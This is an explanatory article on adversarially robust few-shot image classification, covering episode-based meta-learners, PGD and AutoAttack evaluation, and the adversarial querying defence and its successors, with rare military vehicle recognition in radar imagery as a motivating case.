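# Adversarially robust few-shot learning for rarely imaged target classes

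## Few-shot recognition and adversarial examples

Adversarially robust few-shot learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a classifier can learn a new class from a handful of labelled images and still recognise it when someone has altered an image to cause a mistake. It combines the older fields of few-shot learning, which deals with the shortage of images, and adversarial robustness, which deals with the tampering. Most of the research uses small colour photographs of animals and everyday objects.

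A recogniser may have trained on thousands of images of a few dozen well-documented vehicles and then receive only five labelled images of a new type. It must then name that vehicle in unlabelled images, some of which may come from an opponent who has worked out which small changes mislead it. Radar researchers already study this problem without the opponent. Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning For Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, built a method for adding new classes to a radar recogniser from a few images each. *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification* (2025) reports on a network that had trained on no military vehicles and then received between one and a hundred labelled radar images of each, mostly one to ten.

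With an opponent, we must also ask how much robustness remains when a class has only one, five or ten labelled images, and whether methods developed on photographs suit vehicles that cameras and radars have rarely imaged.

### One episode, step by step

Simply retraining a network on the five new images works poorly. The network has far more adjustable weights than five images can determine, so it fits the peculiarities of those images. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) treat this overfitting as the central difficulty. Few-shot learners therefore do most of their learning beforehand, on other classes that have plenty of images, called the base classes. The scarce classes introduced afterwards are the novel classes, and no class belongs to both groups.

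An episode is one small task with its own labelled and unlabelled images. A common kind is 5-way 5-shot with 15 queries per class. "Way" is the number of classes the system must tell apart, and "shot" is the number of labelled images per class. The experimenter picks five classes at random and five labelled images from each. These 25 images form the support set, and the system may learn the new classes only from them. The experimenter then picks 15 other images from each class, and the system receives these 75 queries without labels. It adapts to the support set and assigns each query to one of the five classes. Guessing would score 20% on average, and each query is worth one and a third percentage points of accuracy.

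The result of a single episode is unreliable because the draw may contain five classes that look alike, or a support image that shows mostly background, so researchers average over many episodes. Snell and colleagues used 600 test episodes for their photographs, and Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018) used 10,000 in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*.

Training can also use episodes, drawn from the base classes. In each episode, the system adapts to a support set and is tested on the queries, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce such errors in later episodes. Over thousands of episodes, this process, called meta-learning, makes the network easier to adapt to new classes. The training episodes need not match the test. Snell and colleagues trained with 20-way episodes for 5-way, 5-shot tests, and suspected that the harder task forces the network to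 make finer distinctions. In *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (2019), Lee, Maji and colleagues trained on photographs with 15 labelled images per class and tested with one or five.

The standard episode is simpler than the vehicle case because all five classes are new and every query belongs to one of them. In practice, a recogniser must add the new vehicle to the dozens it can already recognise.

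Many of the episodes in this literature come from two image collections, Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS. Mini-ImageNet has 100 classes of colour photographs, with 600 images per class at 84 by 84 pixels. Researchers commonly use 64 classes for training, 16 for validation (choosing settings) and 20 for testing. CIFAR-FS, which Bertinetto and colleagues introduced, splits the 100 classes of the older CIFAR-100 collection the same way, but its images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

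### How four learners adapt

Four few-shot learners from 2017 to 2019 recur in the work on robustness, largely because *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) tested its defence on them. Later methods are more accurate but still use these learners' ways of adapting. Each learner has a feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The learners differ in how they use the 25 lists from a 5-way 5-shot support set.

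ProtoNet, the learner of Snell and colleagues, averages the five feature vectors of each class to form that class's prototype. It assigns a query to the class with the nearest prototype, measured by squared Euclidean distance, without changing any of the network's weights. By expanding the square, Snell and colleagues show that this rule draws the same straight boundaries as a linear classifier whose weights for each class are twice the prototype. With one shot, the prototype is the feature vector of the single image.

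R2-D2, from Bertinetto and colleagues, leaves the feature extractor fixed within an episode and fits a small linear classifier on top by ridge regression: least squares with a penalty on large weights. Let X be the table of support features, with one row per image, Y the table of correct answers, and λ the strength of the penalty. The best weights W then follow from one formula, with no repeated search:

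W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y

The order of multiplication determines the size of the matrix that must be inverted. On Mini-ImageNet each image gives 72,576 features, and the textbook version of the formula would require inverting a matrix of that width. The version above inverts a matrix with one row per labelled image, so a 5-way 5-shot episode needs only a 25 by 25 matrix. Because every step is ordinary algebra, training can propagate the error on a query back through the formula into the feature extractor.

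MetaOptNet, from Lee and colleagues, also fixes the features but fits a support vector machine, a linear classifier that makes the gap between classes as wide as possible while penalizing support images on the wrong side of the boundary. No single formula gives the solution, but the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, and its size can depend on the number of support images instead of the number of features. Lee and colleagues found that three rounds of a standard solver were enough. They used the conditions that hold at the optimum to pass the query errors back to the feature extractor.

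*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which learns a set of starting weights θ. Given a support set, the learner updates all of these weights with a few steps of gradient descent, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the error on the support set and α is the step size. On Mini-ImageNet, Finn and colleagues took five steps during training and ten at test time. Training adjusts θ to reduce the query error after those steps. Adaptation also changes the feature extractor, and with it any robustness the extractor acquired on the base classes.

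The original papers report these clean accuracies (the share of unaltered queries that the system classifies correctly) for 5-way tasks on Mini-ImageNet.

| Learner | Computed from the support set | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | One average per class | 49.4% | 68.2% |
| R2-D2 | Linear classifier, by ridge regression | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| MetaOptNet | Linear classifier, by support vector machine | 62.6% | 78.6% |
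| MAML | New values for all weights | 48.7% | 63.1% |

Most of MetaOptNet's lead comes from its larger feature extractor. When Lee and colleagues gave ProtoNet the same 12-layer network, ProtoNet's 5-shot accuracy rose to 75.6%. On a small four-layer network, ProtoNet reached 70.7%, compared with 68.8% for MetaOptNet's support vector machine. When two methods use different feature extractors, a difference in their robustness may likewise come from the extractors.

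### Attacks within a budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a classifier err. To measure a classifier's resistance, researchers limit the size of the alteration, usually with a perturbation budget, epsilon, which is the largest change allowed to any colour value of a pixel. These values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the customary budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by up to 8, about 3% of the range. The attacker may change all 21,168 values in a Mini-ImageNet photograph at once.

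The budget is a proxy for the requirement that a person still see the same picture. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopted such a limit and said that fuller notions of visual similarity deserved study. Robust accuracy is the share of queries that the system classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within the budget. In the usual few-shot test, the attacker alters only the queries, after the system has adapted to an unaltered support set.

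Finding the exact worst alteration is infeasible for a large network, so testers search for a damaging one, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel value would affect the classifier's loss (the measure of error that training lowers). The search starts at a random point within the budget, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value that has left the budget back within it, and repeats. Goldblum and colleagues used a step size of 2/255, with seven steps during training and 20 during testing. Ordinary few-shot learners classify almost no photographs correctly in this test.

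A classifier that withstands PGD may still be vulnerable, because PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced such failures to the fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though an adversarial example may be nearby. When they divided the outputs of one published defence by a constant, which does not change its decisions, the same attack began to succeed.

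Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss unaffected by rescaling the classifier's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it still works when gradients are misleading. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but two classifiers, and more than 10% lower for 13. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it and calls it a popular benchmark.

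Few-shot studies have often relied mainly on PGD to measure robustness. The main results of Goldblum and colleagues use 20-step PGD, as do those of *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2022). Robust accuracy measured with any attack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack can only lower it, and the true figure may be well below the one measured with PGD alone.

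### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues expressed the aim in one line:

min over θ of E [ max over δ within ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration and L the loss. The goal is to find the weights that minimize the average loss when each image has undergone the most damaging permitted alteration. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization is the trainer's. A perfect solution would come with a guarantee, since a classifier with low loss under the worst permitted alteration has low loss under all of them.

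The guarantee does not hold in practice because PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Adversarial training takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current network, and then makes an ordinary training step on the altered images with their true labels. With seven rounds of PGD, each batch needs roughly eight passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of its ten classes, the network Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. The procedure cannot be expected to work well on a class with five images, especially since robust learning seems to need more data than ordinary learning. Robust few-shot methods therefore do the adversarial training on the base classes and rely on the robustness carrying over to the new ones.

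### Why some vehicles have so few images

Scarcity in Mini-ImageNet is artificial. Every test class has 600 photographs, and the experimenter hides most of them. The five that remain are a random draw, so they give a fair idea of what the queries will look like. When a class is rarely imaged in practice, the few available images are seldom as representative.

Some vehicles, such as prototypes and those from short production runs, are hard to photograph because few exist. Bertinetto and colleagues use rare species as their example of this kind of inherent data scarcity. Owners may also keep vehicles in closed areas or under cover, so that even a common type is seen only a few times by chance. Researchers cannot always make up the shortage with related data. *Consistency-Regularized GAN for Few-Shot SAR Target Recognition* (2026) gives military targets as a case where additional data of any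 kind remains scarce, and adds that labelling remote-sensing images takes considerable resources and expertise.

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews target recognition with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images from radar echoes gathered along a flight path. It describes collections in which common targets far outnumber rare ones. Zhou, Liu and colleagues expect a good system to cope with few labelled images, resist adversarial perturbations, and handle unfamiliar sensors, which may use another frequency band or a different resolution. Five images of a vehicle from one sensor may give little information about how it would appear in images from another.

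Viewing angle has the same effect. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on radar images of 40 civilian vehicles, always with 230 images per vehicle, and varied the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on held-back images from that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees, where guessing would give 2.5%. Spreading the same 230 images over more angles did not help. None of the images had been adversarially altered. Hundreds of pictures of a vehicle from the wrong angle are thus nearly as inadequate for recognising it as a handful would be, and a handful from a single flight may be both too few and from the wrong angle.

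If a vehicle has no training images at the test angle, accuracy on it is lower when most other vehicles do have them. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy was 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at the test angle. When most vehicles had them, accuracy on the rest fell to 9.0%, because the network misclassified most of their images as vehicles it had been trained on at that angle.

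## Adversarial querying

Few-shot learners trained without a defence classify almost no queries correctly under attack. Goldblum and colleagues attacked three such learners with 20-step PGD, within the usual budget of 8/255. On 5-way 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, ProtoNet classified 70.23% of unaltered queries correctly, R2-D2 73.02% and MetaOptNet 78.12%. Under attack, all three scored 0.00%. They did no better with one shot or on CIFAR-FS. Each score was measured on 150,000 queries, so 0.00% means that at most seven were classified correctly.

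MetaOptNet's support vector machine seeks a wide margin between classes, but this did not make it more resistant to attack. The margin is measured in feature space, while the attacker changes pixels, and a small change to every pixel at once can move an image a long way in feature space.

Goldblum and colleagues also tried adding robustness only during adaptation, by adapting an undefended MAML to each new task on attacked support images. Robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet rose only from 0.03% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.25% to 32.45%, so the robustness has to come from training on the base classes.

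### How small changes add up

A simple example uses one feature, a weighted sum of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 greyscale image, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. Each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. The feature averages 0 for images of class A and 4 for images of class B, so a nearest-prototype rule places the boundary at 2. The rule correctly classifies a class A query with a value of 1.

The attacker brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 8/255 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. One such change moves the feature by only 0.0003, but all of them push in the same direction:

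7,056 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 2.2

The attack moves the query from 1 to 3.2, and the rule assigns it to class B. Even a query at the centre of class A would end up at 2.2, on the wrong side of the boundary. In the opposite direction, the same attack would move a query at the centre of class B from 4 to 1.8. Moving the boundary to protect one class exposes the other, so no classifier that uses this feature alone can withstand the attack, and the feature has to change.

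An attacker can move such a feature by at most the budget multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Shrinking all the weights does not help, because the class centres move closer together in the same proportion. Training must instead change the relative weights of the pixels. Since the centres are 4 apart and each weight is 0.01, the brightness differences between the two classes' average images add up to 400 over all the pixels, or about 14/255 per pixel. The attacker can shift each pixel by 8/255, enough to close more than half of that gap.

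The differences are rarely spread so evenly across pixels. Suppose 1,000 pixels account for 300 of the total difference of 400, or 0.3 each, and the other 6,056 share the remaining 100. If training sets the weights of the 6,056 to zero, the class centres lie at 0 and 3 and the boundary at 1.5. The attacker can then move the feature by only 1,000 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.3. A query a quarter of the way from A to B, like the one above, starts at 0.75, ends at about 1.06 and stays in class A. For a query at its class centre, a pixel helps the classifier more than the attacker only if the classes differ at that pixel by more than 16/255, twice the attacker's budget.

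However, dropping the weights on the 6,056 weak pixels lowers clean accuracy. Those pixels accounted for a quarter of the difference between the classes, and the model now misclassifies some unaltered images that it would have classified correctly with them. A real feature extractor also has many layers of such sums with nonlinear steps in between, so nobody can identify the weights to drop by inspection, and training has to find them through repeated attacks.

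### The objective and the algorithm

Goldblum and colleagues call their method adversarial querying because it attacks the queries in each training episode. Its objective is

min over θ of E [ max over δ within ε of L(F with weights A(θ, S), x + δ, y) ]

This is the objective of ordinary adversarial training, except that x is now a query and the loss is computed on the adapted network. A is the adaptation procedure, and A(θ, S) is the weights of the network F after it has adapted to the support set S. The average E is over episodes and their queries. Ordinary adversarial training makes a network robust on the classes it trains on, whereas adversarial querying searches for starting weights that yield a robust classifier for new classes after adaptation to a few clean images.

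Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw a batch of episodes from the base classes, each with its own support set and queries.
2. Adapt the network to each support set in the learner's usual way, leaving the support images unaltered.
3. Run PGD on every query against the adapted network.
4. Compute the loss on the altered queries with their true labels, trace its gradient back through the adaptation to θ, and adjust θ to lower the loss.

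In the pixel example, step 3 puts the query at 3.2, where the loss is high. Step 4 then reduces the weight of the pixels that help the attacker most and the classifier least. The gradient has to pass through the adaptation because a change to θ moves both the query and the class prototypes.

Adversarial querying adds computation only during training. The finished system adapts to clean support images exactly as an undefended learner does. On four graphics cards, the 60 epochs (rounds of training) that Goldblum and colleagues used take about 11 hours for R2-D2, compared with 4 hours without the attacks. For MetaOptNet, whose solver is slower, the time rises from about 20 hours to 93.

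### Results at one and five shots

The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy after adversarial querying, in per cent, for 5-way tasks under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Learner | Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 33.31 / 17.69 | 52.04 / 27.99 | 42.33 / 26.48 | 63.53 / 40.11 |
| R2-D2 | 37.91 / 20.59 | 57.87 / 31.52 | 52.38 / 32.33 | 69.25 / 44.80 |
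| MetaOptNet | 43.74 / 18.37 | 60.71 / 28.08 | 53.27 / 30.74 | 71.07 / 43.79 |

R2-D2 is the most robust learner in every column. At five shots on Mini-ImageNet, its accuracy under attack rises from 0.00% to nearly a third, while its clean accuracy falls by 15 points. The improvement is large, but accuracy under attack is still poor.

With one Mini-ImageNet photograph per class and every query attacked, ProtoNet and MetaOptNet score below the 20% that guessing would give, and R2-D2 scores only 0.59 points above it. Guessing would score 20% with or without an attack, because a guess doesn't depend on the image. A network can score lower because its answer does depend on the image, which an attacker can change until the answer is wrong. Robust accuracy can therefore fall to zero, as it did for the undefended learners. At one shot, these networks retain some value on unaltered images but almost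 none on attacked ones.

Robust accuracy is lower with one shot than with five mainly because fewer support images reduce clean accuracy. R2-D2's robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet is about 54% of its clean accuracy in both cases, so the attack removes a similar proportion of correct classifications.

R2-D2's 5-shot robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet was 31.52% under PGD with one random starting point and 30.31% with 20, a reassuringly small drop. On CIFAR-FS, however, it rose from 44.80% with one start to 46.57% with 20. Extra starts can only lower a given network's robust accuracy, so the two CIFAR-FS figures probably come from different networks or settings, and a gap of a point or two between methods deserves little weight. Later studies used AutoAttack, but Goldblum and colleagues did not.

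They also tested two defences that clean up an image before an undefended R2-D2 classifies it. DefenseGAN replaces the image with the closest one that an image-generating network can produce, and the other defence removes noise and then increases the resolution. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, robust accuracy was 28.05% with DefenseGAN and 23.00% with the other defence. Clean accuracy was 35.15% with either, about half of what adversarial querying kept. The cleaning networks had trained on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, including those in the test, an advantage they would not have with a rare vehicle.

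### Why only the queries

Adversarial querying attacks the query images during training but not the support images, and Goldblum and colleagues gave two reasons for this. First, in use, the support images are clean and the queries are attacked, so training should lower the loss on attacked queries after clean adaptation. Attacking the support set alone would instead train for clean accuracy after adaptation to altered images. Second, attacking both sets doubles the number of attacks that training must compute.

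They tested the argument with MAML on Mini-ImageNet and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The table gives 5-shot accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the learner adapted to attacked support images at test time as well.

| Attacked during training | Mini-ImageNet, clean | Mini-ImageNet, robust | Omniglot, clean | Omniglot, robust | Omniglot, robust after adapting to attacked images |
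|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.25 | 0.03 | 97.12 | 82.28 | 87.94 |
| Queries | 33.45 | 23.07 | 97.27 | 95.85 | 96.14 |
| Queries and support images | 29.98 | 22.55 | 95.61 | 77.73 | 95.65 |

Attacking both the support and query sets gave no real benefit on either dataset. It scored a point higher on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, but both versions had hardly learned that task, with clean accuracy of 21% to 22%. On Omniglot, it left the learner with a robust accuracy of 77.73%, compared with 82.28% for a learner with no defence. The last column suggests that when MAML's gradient steps always use attacked images in training, it finds starting weights that suit those steps and adapt less well on clean images. When adaptation used attacked images again, robust accuracy returned to 95.65%.

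Five reviewers assessed Goldblum and colleagues' paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which published it in 2020, and several found the case for attacking only queries thin. One considered this choice the central idea and wanted an intuitive or theoretical reason for it. Another still expected that attacking support images would add robustness. Goldblum and colleagues cited the mismatch between training and adaptation in reply, but one reviewer thought this restated the results without explaining them. The area chair, who made the final recommendation on the paper, called the observation "puzzling" but still considered it valuable.

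A fuller answer came a year later from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*. They wrote robust MAML as a single problem with two adjustable weights. One, γ_in, sets how much attacked support images count during adaptation, and the other, γ_out, sets how much attacked queries count in the update of the starting weights:

minimize over θ the average of [ L(θ′, queries) + γ_out R(θ′, queries) ],
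where θ′ minimizes L(θ′, support) + γ_in R(θ′, support), starting from θ

L is the ordinary loss and R is the loss under attack. Adversarial querying is the case where γ_in is zero and γ_out is so large that only the attacked queries count.

Wang and colleagues trained one network with both weights above zero and another with only γ_out above zero, on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet. The two had nearly the same robust accuracy at every attack size tested, from 2/255 to 10/255. Adapting the second network to attacked support images at test time raised its robust accuracy only from 22.9% to 23.5% and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.3 points. They also computed which changes to an image would most increase the activation of a randomly chosen neuron. In both robust networks, the changes traced the outlines and colours of objects and looked much the same before and after adaptation. In plain MAML, the changes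 had no such structure. These results support the idea that robustness is a property of the features, which a few steps on clean images barely change, although images from a single neuron are weak evidence at best.

### ADML, the predecessor

*Adversarial Meta-Learning* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2018) brought attacked images into meta-learning two years before the NeurIPS paper. It introduced ADML, a variant of MAML that makes two adapted copies of the network in each episode. One copy adapts to clean support images and then classifies attacked queries, while the other adapts to attacked support images and classifies clean queries. ADML uses both losses to update the shared starting weights. Adversarial querying also pairs clean support images with attacked queries, so Goldblum and colleagues in effect kept half of ADML and made it work with learners other than MAML.

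ADML lost little accuracy under attack in its original evaluation, but the attack was mild. Yin and colleagues used FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, ADML scored 59.38% on clean queries and 57.03% on attacked ones, while plain MAML fell from 61.45% to 36.65%. Plain MAML fell much further, to 7.36%, when Duan, Kang and colleagues (2022) ran FGSM at nominally the same size in *Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*. In their tests, ADML scored 56.02% on clean queries, 41.96% under FGSM and 35.90% under ten-step PGD.

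Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt ADML and attacked it with 20-step PGD at 8/255. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, ADML scored 47.75% clean and 18.49% robust accuracy, well below the 57.87% and 31.52% of R2-D2 with adversarial querying. They concluded that their method was better on both measures. But part of that advantage comes from R2-D2, which is a stronger learner than MAML. When both methods use MAML, adversarial querying scores 33.45% clean and 23.07% robust, which is 14 points lower than ADML on clean images but nearly 5 points higher under attack. Duan and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction, so the half of ADML that Goldblum and colleagues dropped seems to protect clean accuracy.

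That half may also help against tampering with the support images. In *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, Yin and colleagues attacked every support image. Plain MAML's accuracy on clean queries fell from 61.45% to 41.49%, while ADML's fell only from 59.38% to 58.06%, though again under the weak attack. The more recent *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack that uses PGD to alter support images and significantly reduces accuracy even when only a small fraction of them are poisoned. Adversarial querying assumes a clean support set and does not train against such attacks.

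### The loss of clean accuracy

The reviewers of Goldblum and colleagues objected most seriously to the clean accuracy lost with adversarial querying. One reviewer put the loss at almost 15 to 20 points in some cases and doubted that the method was useful in practice. Another suggested judging a learner by the average of its clean and robust accuracy, since an opponent may or may not attack. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, R2-D2 averages 44.7% with adversarial querying and 36.5% undefended, a lead of 8.2 points, compared with 31.52 points on robust accuracy alone.

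The average assumes that the opponent alters half of all queries. If the share is smaller, the undefended learner may give more correct answers in total. For R2-D2 at five shots, adversarial querying lowers accuracy by 15.15 points on clean queries and raises it by 31.52 points on attacked ones, so it gives more correct answers overall once the opponent alters more than about 32% of queries. This threshold is 46% for R2-D2 at one shot and 54% for MAML at five shots. These thresholds weight all errors equally, so an operator who is particularly worried about deception may prefer adversarial querying even when it lowers total accuracy.

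In their reply, Goldblum and colleagues agreed that the loss of accuracy was an obstacle to deployment, but said that ordinary adversarial training has the same problem. They note in the published paper that the best robust networks on the full ImageNet collection lose twenty points. They also told the reviewers that the loss was smaller with a newer meta-learner, MCT. The area chair did not expect one paper to remove the obstacle but wanted the authors to discuss it, because a classifier with few labelled images has already lost accuracy before any defence reduces it further.

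A defender can adjust the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and Goldblum and colleagues tried this with a variant called meta-TRADES. It replaces the loss on attacked queries with the loss from TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The TRADES loss is the loss on the clean image plus a penalty, scaled by a factor 1/λ, on the difference between the network's outputs for the clean image and its attacked version. With R2-D2 on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, a factor of 3 gave 51.51% clean and 32.30% robust accuracy. Compared with adversarial querying, clean accuracy fell by more than 6 points and robust accuracy rose by less than one. On CIFAR-FS, the same factor lowered clean accuracy by nearly 8 points and raised robust accuracy by under 2.

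Weighting the robustness penalty by a factor of 6 lowered clean accuracy on Mini-ImageNet to 34.29% and robust accuracy to 22.04%. When a reviewer asked why more emphasis on robustness should make a network less robust, Goldblum and colleagues answered that a very large penalty pushes the network towards giving the same answer for every input, which satisfies the penalty perfectly. The reviewer was not persuaded, because in the original work on TRADES only clean accuracy fell as the factor rose. A constant answer would score 20%, so a network with 34% clean accuracy had at most moved partway towards giving one.

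Wang and colleagues improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by keeping the clean queries in the loss. On 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, their robust MAML, with γ_out at 0.2, scored 40.9% clean and 22.9% robust, compared with 29.6% and 24.9% for adversarial querying on the same small network, so clean accuracy rose 11 points while robust accuracy fell 2. Generating the training attacks with one gradient step instead of ten left both scores almost unchanged and cut each epoch from 54 minutes to 44. These robust scores are not comparable with those of Goldblum and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 2/255 on Mini-ImageNet, a quarter of the usual size.

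Duan and colleagues later found that most of this gain came from the choice of weights. When they weighted clean and attacked queries equally, robust MAML scored 37.16% clean and 27.87% robust, close to ADML's 37.77% and 27.15%. Adversarial querying, which has no clean queries in its loss, scored 34.69% and 28.08%. Including clean queries adds two or three points of clean accuracy with little loss of robustness. Weighting them more heavily raises clean accuracy further but reduces robustness.

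To improve both scores at once, Wang and colleagues turned to images without labels. They took as many extra images from ImageNet as Mini-ImageNet contains, and added contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to different versions of the same image. The versions come from cropping, rotating or otherwise transforming it. For an image with features r, a transformed copy with features r⁺ and other images with features r⁻, the extra loss is

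−log [ exp(r·r⁺/τ) / ( exp(r·r⁺/τ) + Σ exp(r·r⁻/τ) ) ]

where τ is a scaling constant. The loss is small when the image lies much closer to its own copy than to any other image. Nothing in the formula requires a label. The attacked version of an image can serve as one more copy, so the same loss also draws attacked images back towards their originals.

With contrastive learning, robust MAML reached 38.60% clean accuracy and 26.81% robust accuracy, which is 9 and 1.9 points higher than adversarial querying. On CIFAR-FS, where the perturbation budget was 8/255 and the unlabelled images came from another collection, clean and robust accuracy rose by 10 and 3 points at one shot and by 5.6 and 1.3 points at five. The method therefore mainly recovers clean accuracy. The extra images account for only part of the benefit. When Wang and colleagues used them with a TRADES penalty and no contrastive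 loss, clean accuracy on Mini-ImageNet was 37.1% and robust accuracy was 25.51%.

Duan and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the fall in clean accuracy. They counted how many independent directions are needed to describe 90% of the variation in a network's features for clean images. When trained with one support image per class, plain MAML needed 80 and robust MAML needed 22. With five support images, the counts were 157 and 71. A network trained to resist attack appears to keep fewer distinctions between images, much as the robust feature in the pixel example ignores most of the pixels. The counts do not establish that having fewer directions lowers clean accuracy, and Duan and colleagues claim only that it may.

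Because the count rises with the number of support images, they tried training with more images per class than the test would provide. For 1-shot tests on Mini-ImageNet, training with two images per class raised clean accuracy to 41.68% and kept robust accuracy at 28.12%. Training with six images gave 43.82% clean accuracy, close to the 45.00% of plain MAML, and 26.71% robust accuracy. The benefit is specific to robust training, since plain MAML got worse at 1-shot tasks when it trained with more images. It is also mostly limited to 1-shot tests. In 5-shot tests, training with six images instead of five raised clean accuracy by about one point and lowered robust accuracy by half a point.

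Network size also matters. Duan and colleagues tested adversarial querying with a 12-layer extractor instead of a four-layer one, at the small budget of 2/255. It lowered 1-shot clean accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by only 4 points, from 53.27% to 49.36%, and raised robust accuracy from 3.00% to 32.40%. On CIFAR-FS at 8/255, with the four-layer network, adversarial querying still lowered clean accuracy by 18 points, and training with two images per class recovered more than 10 of them.

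### What the original tests left out

The reviewers also complained that the image collections were small and that base and novel classes came from the same collection. A learner trained on Mini-ImageNet photographs was tested only on other Mini-ImageNet photographs. One reviewer asked for Meta-Dataset, a larger benchmark that tests learners on kinds of images unlike those they trained on. According to the area chair, Goldblum and colleagues settled this in their reply with additional experiments on Meta-Dataset and on Reptile, a relative of MAML. Their published paper includes neither those experiments nor the results with MCT. Its experiments use Mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS and Omniglot, so they provide little evidence about a learner that trains on common vehicles from one sensor and is tested on a rare vehicle from another.

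Several reviewers also considered the method an almost direct application of adversarial training to episodes, and the area chair recommended acceptance chiefly for the breadth of the experiments. Its simplicity is probably one reason researchers still compare other methods with it. *MAD* (2023) calls it well known and describes a 2021 successor, Long-Term Cross-Adversarial Training, that has similar effects but needs half the adversarial training time. Researchers have since tried other designs for robust few-shot learning. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) presents a few-shot network meant to withstand both adversarial and natural disturbances, and *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) adjusts the prompts of large image-and-text models using 1, 4 or 16 labelled images per class. The most direct challenge to adversarial querying came from Subramanya and Pirsiavash, who found that a robust few-shot learner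 does not need episodes during training.

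## Training on episodes or on all base classes at once

Ordinary adversarial training, without episodes, teaches the network to distinguish all 64 base classes of Mini-ImageNet at once. The trainer then discards the 64-way classifier, freezes the feature extractor, and fits a small new classifier to each new task's support set. This is a form of transfer learning. In adversarial querying, by contrast, the network has to distinguish only the few classes in each episode.

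Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about which kind of training gives more robust features. Training on episodes resembles the test, because the loss is low only when the features work with a classifier built from a few images. But Subramanya and Pirsiavash suggest that a network learns more about how classes differ when it trains on many of them together. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) add in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations* that training on a great many small tasks may make a network overfit to the base classes and so lose robustness on new ones.

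### The first comparison

Goldblum and colleagues trained the same networks both on episodes and on all base classes at once. For the second, transfer version, they adversarially trained each network with seven-step PGD, then put each learner's usual classifier on top. The table gives this version's clean and robust accuracy, in per cent, on 5-way 5-shot tasks, and the percentage points that adversarial querying added to each.

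| Learner | Mini-ImageNet, all classes at once | Added by episodes | CIFAR-FS, all classes at once | Added by episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 31.14 / 22.31 | 20.90 / 5.68 | 45.98 / 35.63 | 17.55 / 4.48 |
| R2-D2 | 39.13 / 25.33 | 18.74 / 6.19 | 53.26 / 33.33 | 15.99 / 11.47 |
| MetaOptNet | 50.23 / 22.45 | 10.48 / 5.63 | 60.72 / 35.11 | 10.35 / 8.68 |
| MAML | 32.79 / 18.03 | 0.66 / 5.04 | – | – |

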